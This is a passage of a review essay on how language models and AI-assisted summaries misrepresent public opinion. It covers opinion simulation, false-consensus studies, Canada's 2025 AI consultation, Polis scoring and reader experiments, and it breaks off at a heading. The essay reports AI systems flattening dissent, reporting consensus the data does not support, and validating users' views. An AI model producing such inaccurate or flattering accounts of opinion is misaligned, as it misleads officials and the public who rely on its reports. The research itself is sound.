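Some researchers use a model to simulate the public and can then compare its answers with a real survey. Kim, Wang and colleagues did this in December 2025 in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral and Phi-4. The models predicted how 978 people had answered 20 questions in a US climate survey, using each person's demographic profile. The predictions varied 27.9% less than the real answers.

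Part of that loss would occur even if a model had perfect information about every demographic group. Two people of the same age, race, income and politics often disagree about the climate, but a model that makes one best prediction from their shared profile gives both the same answer. The group averages were also too close together, which this does not explain. In general, the models overstated concern in the less concerned groups and understated it in the more concerned ones.

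One important exception was that, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, the models understated the concern of very conservative respondents more than that of any other group in the main analysis. Someone relying on these simulations might therefore underestimate both the overall range of opinion and how much very conservative Americans care about the climate.

The results also depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. When they had the model answer 20 times as one member of a demographic group, the answers were far too uniform, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the real one on average. When they asked it once for the percentage who would give each answer,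 the standard deviation was 0.042 too high. The direct question also produced answers closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of cases.

So the model could estimate reasonably well how divided people were, but its role-play answers did not show this. Gong and colleagues tested only one small model, and they acknowledge that summaries of the survey may have been in its training data. Still, their result is good evidence against the view that language models always understate disagreement.

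Simulated discussions add another source of error, because the AI agents in Shao's replays reached full consensus much more often than the people they represented. Their agreement also did not mean they were right. When Shao replaced the logic puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 74.0% of all groups running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

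### Guessing what most people think

In psychology, the "false consensus effect" is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The term applies to guesses about the public rather than reports on collected opinions, but a model with this tendency might fill gaps in its data with its own answers.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, repeated a classic 1977 experiment with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They described four everyday situations, each with two options, and asked the models what share of the public would agree with a choice. When the models chose for themselves, they nearly always picked the same option in most situations, so the researchers instead told each model which option it had chosen.

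In a situation involving a vote on space research, GPT-4 estimated that 60% of the public would vote in favour when the prompt said it had voted in favour itself, and 40% when the prompt said it had voted against. People in the 1977 study gave average estimates of 65.7% and 48.5%. Across the four models and four situations, the assigned choice made a statistically significant difference in 12 of 16 cases, though the difference was usually smaller than among people.

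At least one of GPT-4's two estimates must be wrong, but the study had no measure of real public opinion to show which. Because the researchers assigned the choices, the result shows only that a stated choice can sway a model's estimate, not that the model projects opinions of its own. Prompting could reduce or strengthen the effect. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason before answering, the 20-point difference on space research fell to 0.3 points. When they asked it to reason and then reconsider, the difference in another situation rose from 8.3 points to 24.5.

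*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) is a larger study that did not use assigned choices. It asked 35 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus, whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements and whether most people would. Answers from 2,046 people showed which side had the majority. The models gave different answers to the two questions only about 10% of the time.

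This could mean that models project their views onto the public, or equally that they adopt the view they expect most people to hold. Either way, they often misjudged the majority. The best performer, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% on a measure that combines agreeing with the majority and predicting it. Most models did about equally well on both, so Mixtral probably misjudged the majority on nearly a fifth of the statements. The yes-or-no format also prevented models from reporting a close division. Of 21 people who judged the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed, which "most people agree" describes poorly.

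Models can also mistake what people say in public for what they privately think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) set up groups of AI agents in which 80% privately opposed a policy but many went along with it in discussion. It then asked the dissenting agents what share of the group opposed the policy. GPT-4o agents estimated 49.4% on average, and 58.1% of them put opposition below half, wrongly taking the supporters for the majority. Only 15.1% of GPT-4o-mini agents made that mistake. The paper's figures for Kimi-K2.7 contradict each other. It reports an average estimate of 41.7%, but also that only 0.1% of agents gave an estimate below 50%.

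These wrong majority claims resemble false consensus reports more closely than a low representativeness score does. But the agents had heard a misleading discussion, which might have misled people too. The study did not test what a model reports when it can see everyone's private view.

### When the model has everyone's preferences

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in August 2026. Each model received two users' complete ratings of five options and had to recommend one option for both. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating was not the one that left the less satisfied user best off. In one example, the users rated option C 1 and 9, and option D 4 and 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the less satisfied user.

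When the prompt only asked for a joint recommendation, the models named a single option in 93.3% to 97.9% of these cases. When users said they wanted to decide on the trade-off themselves, the models almost never named a single option. They explained which option each approach favoured and asked the users to choose. When the two users shared a favourite under the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8%. The models could therefore usually distinguish an easy choice from a contested one, but they rarely left a contested choice open unless told to.

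Lack of skill does not explain this, because the models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials in which Du named the rule to apply. But when Du repeated a prompt that named no rule, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its recommendation in 20.4% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 10.0%.

The users had asked for a recommendation, so recommending option C is not a false report. The response would become a false report if the model added that both users would be happy with C, but Du did not measure how often that happened. The test involved only two users, so it could not include a majority cycle, which needs at least three people.

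The earlier *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2025) did examine how models justified their choices. It gave four small models random ratings by groups of four people and asked for ten recommended items with an explanation. Many explanations cited the items' popularity without defining it, for instance by describing them as "well-liked by the group". Llama 3.1 8B did this in 55.8% of cases when the members' ratings were far apart and 55.5% when they were closer together. Phi-4 14B seldom did it.

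A phrase that appears equally often whether or not people agree is no evidence of whether they agree. But Waterschoot and colleagues did not check whether the phrase was true of the recommended items, and members of a divided group may still all like a few of the same items. Their "uniform" groups were also only somewhat less divided than the others, because every rating was random.

### The missing test

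No published study appears to have given a language model rankings that contain a majority cycle, or data from an evenly split population, and scored the model's report of what the group wants. The central claim, that language models will report a majority or an agreement in such cases, is therefore untested.

Some existing benchmarks supply rankings but do not ask models to report what the rankings show. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a GPT model received 20 statements and the rankings of 20 simulated voters and had to select one statement. A voting-based method made better selections, but the study did not test what the model would have claimed about the voters' support. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark built on ranked ballots in which the models cast votes themselves.

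The indirect results allow different predictions. The models in Du's study applied rules perfectly to small tables, so a current model might count the 100 rankings for the empty site, find the cycle and report it. But the same models usually gave a single answer unless told to leave the choice open. A council that asks "what do residents want?" implies that there is one answer, so a model might give one even if it could have found the cycle.

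The form of the data could also matter. A table of rankings leaves little to interpret, but a consultation usually yields written comments, from which the model must first infer what each person prefers. DeliberationBank shows that unusual opinions tend to fare somewhat worse in summaries of such comments, but not whether the errors are large enough for an even split to be reported as a majority. Presenting planted profiles both as tables and as comments could separate mistakes in reading people's opinions from mistakes in describing the result.

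## Deployed systems: public consultations and opinion platforms

When a government consults the public, nobody knows the correct summary in advance, so outsiders can check an AI-assisted summary only if they can read the responses. Canada's government published the responses to its 2025 consultation on AI strategy, and several critics have used them to dispute the consensus the government reported.

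### Canada's consultation on AI

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October 2025. It asked 26 open questions under eight headings, including research, infrastructure and public trust. More than 11,300 people sent about 64,600 answers. The minister for AI also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who wrote 32 reports.

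Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) released its summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy*, in February 2026. To produce it, ISED built a pipeline from the language models Command A (Cohere), GPT-5 nano (OpenAI), Claude Haiku (Anthropic) and Gemini Flash (Google). The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and checked that the pipeline put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Officials then drafted the summary from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

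Across 64,600 answers, the 90% standard would allow about 6,460 mistakes, enough to misfile every answer from a group that wrote a tenth of them. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* pointed out that ISED did not explain how it measured success or what prompts it used. The standard also applies only to the sorting, not to the sentences that officials wrote afterwards.

In one of those sentences, from its conclusion, ISED reported "general consensus among participants" about what would lead the public to trust AI: openness, clear responsibility and strong oversight, backed by certification, outside audits and efforts to teach people about the technology. Six pages earlier, ISED had written that stakeholders "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". Both statements could be true, because people who disagree about AI may still agree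 about what would make it trustworthy. But ISED gave no figures for either, and its percentages describe only who responded. The department's web page about the consultation, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, lists key themes but leaves out the division.

The 26 questions could not have established a consensus on this point, because none asked whether people supported certification or audits, or whether Canada should promote AI at all. The closest asked how Canada could build public trust in AI while addressing its risks. Anyone who thought no certificate could make AI trustworthy had to reject that question's premise.

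Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that a group of civil society organisations and individuals boycotted the consultation and set up their own. Even unanimous answers would therefore not have shown that Canadians agreed. Scassa calls ISED's finding a "rather convenient consensus". She argues that audits and certification are little more than self-regulation unless a wider legal framework backs them, and notes that ISED's own pages record repeated calls for stricter rules.

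By the standards set out at the start, ISED's claim of consensus is unsupported, though nobody has shown that it is false.

### The experts' disagreements

Michael Geist, a colleague of Scassa's, compared ISED's summary of the 32 task force reports with summaries he generated using ChatGPT and Perplexity. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) argues that the government concealed real disputes. Nearly all the experts thought that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted new rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment, hurt Canadian firms and cover technologies that Canada does not control. According to Geist, ISED presented trust as a settled aim and left out most of this disagreement.

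One weakness in his comparison is that he asked the chatbots for areas of disagreement as well as major themes, so they would report more disagreement than a summary organised by theme. They may also have misread the reports. But ISED's text supports his main charge on its own. Its summaries of the task force reports cover eight subjects and don't describe any dispute between members. On regulation, they report "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined frameworks.

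Geist's example of public funding shows how this can happen even when each item in a summary is accurate. Some experts thought that grants shielded firms from competition, and wanted the government to buy Canadian firms' products instead. Geist writes that the summary doesn't engage with the issue, but ISED does mention both policies favourably, recording support for performance-based grants and a "broad consensus" on modernising procurement. However, it leaves out that some experts wanted one policy in place of the other. When the policies are listed as separate themes, they seem to be two recommendations that go together.

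### An audit of two summaries

The most detailed check of the public responses is by Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*. Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined the English responses on two of the eight subjects, education and public trust. ISED had summarised each subject in six sentences. The audit had four steps:

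1. A language model turned each person's response and each summary sentence into an embedding.
2. Each response received a coverage score, which is its similarity to the closest of the six sentences. In symbols, c(i) = max cos(eᵢ, sⱼ), where eᵢ is the embedding of response i, sⱼ is that of sentence j, and the maximum is taken over the six sentences.
3. For comparison, Mahajan replaced the six sentences with six randomly drawn responses, and repeated this 2,000 times.
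4. Mahajan classed a person as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,496 | 2,757 |
| Average coverage by the official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage by six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Official summary compared with random responses | 9.1% worse | 8.0% worse |
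| People classed as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

The comparison with random quotations favours the quotations, so the summary's worse result may not be as serious a failure as it sounds. Each response combined one person's answers to up to three questions, so six responses could contain much more text than six sentences. The quotations were also written in the same everyday style as the responses they were supposed to cover. Mahajan's methods include a restyled version of the official summary to separate the effect of wording from that of content, but the main results don't include its score.

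The statistical evidence is also weaker than Mahajan suggests. Mahajan reports a probability below 0.001 that a random draw would score as low as the official summaries, but both summaries scored only about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw. If the scores of the draws follow a bell curve, nearly 2% of them would be that low.

The total share of people excluded is almost no guide to the summaries themselves. The cutoff is one standard deviation below the average score, and on a bell curve 15.9% of values fall below that point. If officials had written a much better summary that raised everyone's score equally, the same people would have counted as excluded. Moving the cutoff to half a standard deviation below the average raises the education figure to 31.8%, close to the 30.9% expected on a bell curve.

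The breakdown by opinion is more informative because the cutoff does not determine which people fall below it. Mahajan used software to cluster similar responses, and GPT-4o-mini named each cluster based on ten typical responses. The table shows the clusters most relevant to the argument.

| Subject | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
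| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
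| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries systematically left out dissent. Four of the clusters with high exclusion rates fit that conclusion, but the sceptics about AI in education were almost fully covered. The 415 people in a cluster labelled "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness" also seem to have been almost fully covered. The paper's main text gives no exclusion rate for them, but five other clusters account for about 412 of the 422 people excluded on the subject of trust, so at most about 10 of the excluded people could be from this cluster. ISED's summary of that subject mentions "strong skepticism toward generative AI", which may explain why so few of them were excluded.

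The result for the transparency and regulation cluster is harder to explain. Half the people in it counted as excluded, even though ISED's summary opens with the statement that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. Either the cluster's label describes their views badly, or the score is a poor measure of whether a view reached the summary.

Two texts can be similar without agreeing. "AI needs independent audits" and "independent audits of AI are pointless" share most of their words and would probably have similar embeddings, so someone can score well against a sentence they reject. A low score can also be misleading, because a summary may cover a person's view in different words. Mahajan gives the example of a response predicting that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary might fairly describe this as a concern about job displacement, although the embeddings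 of the two texts are some distance apart. Mahajan accepts that a low score is a reason to investigate and not proof of exclusion.

Another part of the audit comes closer to detecting a false report of consensus. GPT-4o-mini compared each of the six sentences in the education summary with the most similar responses. It judged that four toned down what people had said, one matched their position and one reversed it. The sentence classed as a reversal also seems to tone down the responses, because ISED wrote that respondents valued critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the closest responses wanted critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. On the trust summary, GPT-4o-mini's repeated judgments disagreed too often for Mahajan to rely on them.

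Mahajan attributes the gaps to the way language models summarise, but the audit can't establish that because it compares the raw responses with the published text. Models sorted the responses and officials drafted the text, and either step could have removed the dissent. Scassa points out that people also spin consultation results. If ISED published the pipeline's output from before officials edited it, outsiders could find out which stage caused the gaps.

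The audit also did not cover the conclusion in which ISED claimed general consensus, but its clusters suggest which answers to check. The people grouped under distrust of oversight and rejection of AI make up 19% of those who answered on trust. If most of them doubt that audits and certificates would earn their trust, the claim is false. Someone would have to read their answers to find out.

### What counts of themes can support

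BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to supply the numbers missing from ISED's summary by searching the responses for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. BetaKit concluded in its headline that the public was divided.

The public may well be divided, but these counts only show what people wrote about. A respondent who dismissed worries about ethics used the same keywords as one who shared them, and anyone who discussed both growth and privacy was counted on both sides. The questions also affected the result, since many were directly about industry, investment and adoption.

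The UK government has tools that count themes more carefully. One of them, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample of responses.

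Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes another tool, which the department developed with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute. Language models propose a list of themes, and staff review it. Several models then judge which themes each response belongs to, and the tool records a match only when most of them agree. This agreement between models does not measure how many people hold a view. Requiring a majority can reduce random errors, but a response that divides the models may end up without a theme, and this seems most likely to happen to unusual opinions.

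The tool's developers focused their limited staff time on checking the list of themes. They concluded that this review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. They also found that the tool matched responses to themes less accurately for some demographic groups. A department could therefore have a complete list of themes and still undercount the people who raised some of them.

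Even accurate topic counts don't show how many people support a proposal. Suppose 100 residents comment on the cycle lane, and a tool finds that 60 mention safety and 55 mention parking. The council can report that these were common topics, and a critic can check this by reading the comments. But the council can't report a majority for the lane, because supporters and opponents may both mention safety. Counting more specific themes, such as "opposes the lane because of lost parking", would show how many commenters took that position.

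Those counts would still describe only the people who chose to respond. An organised campaign can inflate them, and AI makes that easier. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that a tool for objecting to UK planning applications already exists. Schmitz suggests allowing each citizen only one submission. That would limit flooding, but it wouldn't make respondents typical of the public.

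Unlike a phrase such as "general consensus", a count shows readers how many responses support a claim. ISED's pipeline sorted responses by theme and sentiment, so the department could probably have printed such counts next to its claims. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, the minister's office did not explain.

### How Polis finds consensus

Polis, an opinion platform that several governments have used, avoids many of these problems by having people vote on one another's statements. It works as follows:

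1. Participants write statements of up to 140 characters and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to a statement.
2. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
3. It places people with similar votes close together on a map, and divides them into between two and five opinion groups.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, and multiplies the shares together. The statements with the highest products are the ones on which it reports consensus.

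The last step estimates the share of a group that agrees with a statement as (A + 1) / (N + 2), where N is the number of people in the group who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. Adding 1 to A and 2 to N keeps the estimate near one half when few people have voted.

Suppose the software divides the town with the cycle lane into its two camps. Everyone in one camp agrees with "Build the lane" and nobody in the other does, so the statement scores close to zero, although 52 of the 100 residents agree with it. If 80% of one camp and 75% of the other agree with "The high street needs more benches", that statement scores about 0.6. Polis would correctly report agreement on the benches but not on the lane.

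The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that develops Polis, makes this case in *Group Informed Consensus*. It designed the score to counter the "tyranny of the majority", so that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members unite against it. This improves on a simple total. In a town that splits 78 to 22, an overall approval of 78% might come entirely from the larger camp. High approval in both camps means that people who usually vote differently have voted the same way on a statement that anyone can read.

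But Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) show in *The Structure of Bridging* that multiplying the shares can produce odd results. For example, 100 people might be split into groups of 70 and 30, with two statements that each have 60 approvals.

| | Approval in the group of 70 | Approval in the group of 30 | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Second statement | 43% | 100% | 0.43 |

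The second statement scores higher, although most of the larger group doesn't approve of it. A council that presented it as common ground would be reporting a false consensus. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which favours the first statement.

Blair and colleagues object more fundamentally that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. A statement may unite the two groups on the map while splitting the population along another line, such as age. Their alternative scores a statement by dividing participants into those who approve of another statement and those who don't, measuring how well the scored statement does on both sides, and averaging the results over all the other statements.

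The choice of groups matters more because the groups are partly a product of the software. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis reports two to five groups, so it would split even a united population in two and would have to merge a sixth camp with another. It also starts each new grouping from the previous one, so the groups in the exported data cannot be reproduced from the votes alone. Gelauff found that participants had access to less than half of the statements, and advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns that its consensus score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

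### Agreement without a common position

Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, tried Polis once. He told the anthropologist Janet Connor that the statements in his trial had no substantive connection with one another, yet the platform had identified consensus among them. He doubted that "consensus" was the right word. His association gave up on Polis, partly for this reason and partly over data protection concerns.

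Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, explains that Polis analyses only patterns of votes, not what the statements mean. De la Rive Box expected a shared position that people had worked out in discussion, but received a list of popular statements. Connor argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds, rather than something people achieve by talking. On this view, the platform creates "illusions of consensus" because it separates opinions from the conflicts and relationships that formed them.

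The votes can be right even when the statements are unrelated, since residents can agree about both benches and bin collections. But presenting the list as a joint programme risks describing a package that nobody chose, as in the earlier example of three separate proposals. Even if 80% of people support each of five statements, every person could still reject one of them, so that nobody supports the whole list.

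Connor is also right that votes cannot replace discussion for every purpose. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* lists "rough consensus" among the things Polis is meant to reveal. The internet engineers described earlier use the same phrase, but they require a group to address its members' objections. Polis participants can't reply to one another, so a vote of 95 to 5 doesn't show whether anyone has answered the five. But Connor has little evidence that users share these doubts. She found no public criticism like de la Rive Box's, and Polis's developers did not respond to her.

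Her criticism is stronger for an experiment in which a language model wrote the statements. The developers gave Anthropic's Claude the comments from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude summarised them, then used the summaries to write six new comments likely to win consensus. In one, Claude granted that people disagree on some issues, then wrote that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community".

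The residents had already agreed on much more specific things. They voted 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it, and 446 to 14 for more competition between cable companies and an end to price gouging. None of Claude's six statements mentions either issue. A council that read only those statements would have learned that residents agreed, but would not have found any agreement it could act on.

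The developers never put Claude's statements to the residents, so nobody knows how many would have supported them. The experiment also dates from 2023, and current models might do much better if given the votes.

Newer evidence suggests that such general statements win less support than Connor thinks they might. It also casts doubt on the same assumption in the example of the vague draft about a safe high street. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from Polis conversations for ambiguity and compared the scores with the statements' support in the less favourable of two opinion groups. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over both groups. The pattern was similar in collective statements from groups that began with both supporters and opponents of a proposal, where ambiguity did not attract the opponents and made the supporters less enthusiastic.

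One likely reason is that people distrust a proposal when they can't tell what it would involve. This counts against the idea that an AI system can win support just by making a proposal vague. The result may not apply to a sentence that leaves out the proposal, as the draft about the high street did.

### Answers drawn from Reddit

On other platforms, an AI system summarises discussions in which nobody voted on a common set of statements. Reddit Answers, for example, searches Reddit posts and comments and combines what it finds into a single reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions, three times each, and compared the replies with 14.68 million comments from the discussions it drew on.

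The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal or directive language than personal accounts, and its replies contained much less first-person language than their sources. A comment such as "This worked for me" can therefore become general advice. Goyal and colleagues were concerned that such replies make a varied discussion look like a consensus, but they did not measure how often the replies claimed agreement or whether those claims were true.

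Their results do show that the replies would be a poor basis for such a claim. They cite earlier experiments which found that a comment's first ratings influence later ones, so a prominent comment may owe its position partly to luck. A reply that presented several prominent comments as what Reddit users think would describe the comments that most readers saw and leave out everyone who disagreed further down the page.

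## Experiments and surveys on readers and decision-makers

A false report of consensus matters most when someone acts on it. The two towns from the first section show four errors a council could make after reading such a report.

### Four errors in deciding

Underestimating opposition can cause problems even when the decision is sound. If the council deciding on the cycle lane reads that residents agree on building it, the council has little reason to meet the shopkeepers or plan for a legal challenge, and it then faces opposition from up to 48 of its 100 residents. A council that knew about the split might still build the lane, since 52 residents want it, but it could first find out what the others fear and perhaps move the parking spaces round the corner.

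In the town with the empty site, the park wins under plurality and housing wins under the Borda count, using the same 100 rankings. A report that "residents chose the park" would lead councillors to treat the procedure's result as the public's choice. A councillor who prefers housing may feel bound to defer to the residents, even though the park won only because the council or its software supplier selected plurality. Nobody is then likely to ask whether plurality was the right rule.

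The same council may expect its decision to last. But 60 residents already prefer the clinic to the park, so a campaign for the clinic could win a vote before building starts. The cycle lane has a real majority, but would lose it if three of its 52 supporters changed sides. Some decisions last even without residents' support because they are expensive to reverse, which is why few towns dig up a finished park.

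Finally, a council that thinks it has an answer stops looking for others. The dispute over the cycle lane may really be about parking, and a route along the next street might suit both sides. The empty site might have room for a clinic with flats above it. Nobody knows how residents would rank these options, and the council won't ask them if it believes the matter is settled.

No published experiment appears to have given decision-makers a false AI report of consensus and recorded what they did. The closest evidence comes from experiments on people who read AI summaries and from studies of politicians who receive information about public opinion.

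### How readers respond to summaries of opinion

Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions and tested two kinds of AI summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the discussion in prose. According to a review of the study, CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives* (2026), the participants were in the US, and the six threads imitated Reddit, with either civil or toxic comments that the researchers had generated with GPT-4.5.

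The percentages moved readers towards the majority view more than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were and reduced how much readers changed their opinions.

False balance misleads readers into thinking the two sides are closer in size than they are, whereas a false consensus report misleads them into thinking one side hardly exists. The result for prose summaries is therefore closer to a missed consensus, and it does not show that AI-written prose makes people see agreement. A council that missed a consensus in this way might wrongly think a town was evenly split and abandon a plan that 90% of residents wanted.

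The result for percentages is more relevant to false consensus. If an arbiter misread the comments and announced that 80% of residents supported the cycle lane, some readers would probably move towards that supposed majority. A second consultation might then find more support than the first, partly because of the mistake. This is an inference, because Govers and colleagues compared kinds of summary, not true percentages with false ones. People with a shop on the affected street may also hold firmer views than people reading an invented thread.

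The finding also complicates the advice to publish counts instead of phrases such as "general consensus", because even an accurate count may sway people who are still deciding. A council can avoid most of this influence by releasing the counts after the consultation closes.

People tend to follow a supposed majority even when no AI is involved. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues. Nearly 400 people read a blog post that either accepted or rejected human-caused climate change, followed by ten comments that all took one side. The comments changed how much agreement readers perceived, and this perception was linked to their own views on the climate. It is less certain that perceived agreement changed those views, because the researchers could assign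 the comments at random but not the perceptions.

Lewandowsky used unanimous comments to make the effect as strong as possible, and told Dolan that nobody yet knew how many dissenters it would take to eliminate the effect. An AI summary that omits the dissenters makes a mixed discussion look like one of these unanimous threads.

In the largest experiment on AI summaries, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The table gives the difference from the group without a summary, in standard deviations.

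| What the researchers measured | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of 0.25 is modest: it would put the average reader of the summary ahead of about 60% of the people who saw none. Readers' support for policies, the outcome closest to a council's concerns, moved reliably only after they read about harms. The summaries described health topics and made no claims about what other people thought, so the results show that a short AI text can shift opinion, but not that a report of consensus would.

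Summaries may also reduce the number of people who join a discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which people who saw AI summaries wrote better comments but took part less. The evidence is mixed, since according to the CHI 2026 map review, the summaries in the study by Govers and colleagues had no significant effect on people's willingness to engage. If the reduction is real, a council that publishes a summary halfway through a consultation could receive better replies but fewer of them, and might miss a useful suggestion from a resident who would otherwise have replied.

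### Do people trust an AI system's account more than a person's?

Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same account of public opinion and telling half of them that a person had written it. No such study seems to exist. The nearest evidence comes from shopping, where summaries of reviews are presented as what buyers think. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews. Both the summaries and the reviews changed what participants thought of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

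Participants said they preferred the reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them. An official who says "I always go back to the original responses" may also rely on the summary more than they realise. But officials have more at stake than shoppers and may read more carefully.

Xu and colleagues found that several of their effects were stronger among people who generally trusted AI more. The study did not include summaries that participants believed a person had written, so it can't be used to tell whether an AI label increases or reduces a summary's influence.

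Readers may also trust an AI system more when it agrees with them. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought a chatbot that validated their views was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. If officials react the same way, they will be least likely to check a report of consensus when it supports what they already wanted to do.

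### What politicians believe about the public

Officials often misjudge public opinion even when AI is not involved. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from American politicians in 2012 and 2014. In the main survey, state legislators and candidates estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various statements. The researchers compared these estimates with a national survey of 56,200 people that used nearly the same wording.

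| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57.5% | 39.0% |
| Same-sex marriage | 56.6% | 49.6% |
| Abortion always available as a choice | 55.3% | 46.0% |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 43.6% | 47.1% |
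| Police power to question suspected illegal immigrants | 38.2% | 50.1% |

On five of the seven policies, the average estimate and the actual figure fall on opposite sides of 50%, although two of those estimates are within half a point of 50%. The largest error was about background checks, the policy closest to having a consensus behind it. The average politician thought the public was evenly divided on them. Decision-makers can therefore badly misjudge public opinion by overestimating division as well as by underestimating it.

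Some politicians also misjudged which view the majority held. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians on average believed that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

In Broockman and Skovron's study, politicians' estimates of public support rose and fell with actual support from one district to another, but the politicians overestimated support for conservative positions nearly everywhere. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians learn about the public mainly from the people who contact them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the House of Representatives. One conservative group's strategy memo advised supporters to pack town hall meetings so that representatives would feel that a majority opposed President Obama's agenda.

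The direction of this bias may have changed since 2014, as the researchers expected it could, but the cause they suggest still matters for AI arbiters. Even a perfectly accurate AI summary of a politician's mail would reproduce the same bias if anyone took it to describe the whole district.

In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, a researcher describes a later study of elites outside elected office. It found a large false consensus effect, meaning that these elites believed the public shared their own opinions. The effect was no stronger among those who relied on partisan sources. The interviewer notes that the study gives less support to the idea of a general conservative bias.

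These findings somewhat weaken the case against AI reports. A council that ignores an imperfect summary may rely instead on its own impressions, which could be worse. The fair comparison is between the AI report and what the council would otherwise have believed.

### What officials do with opinion data

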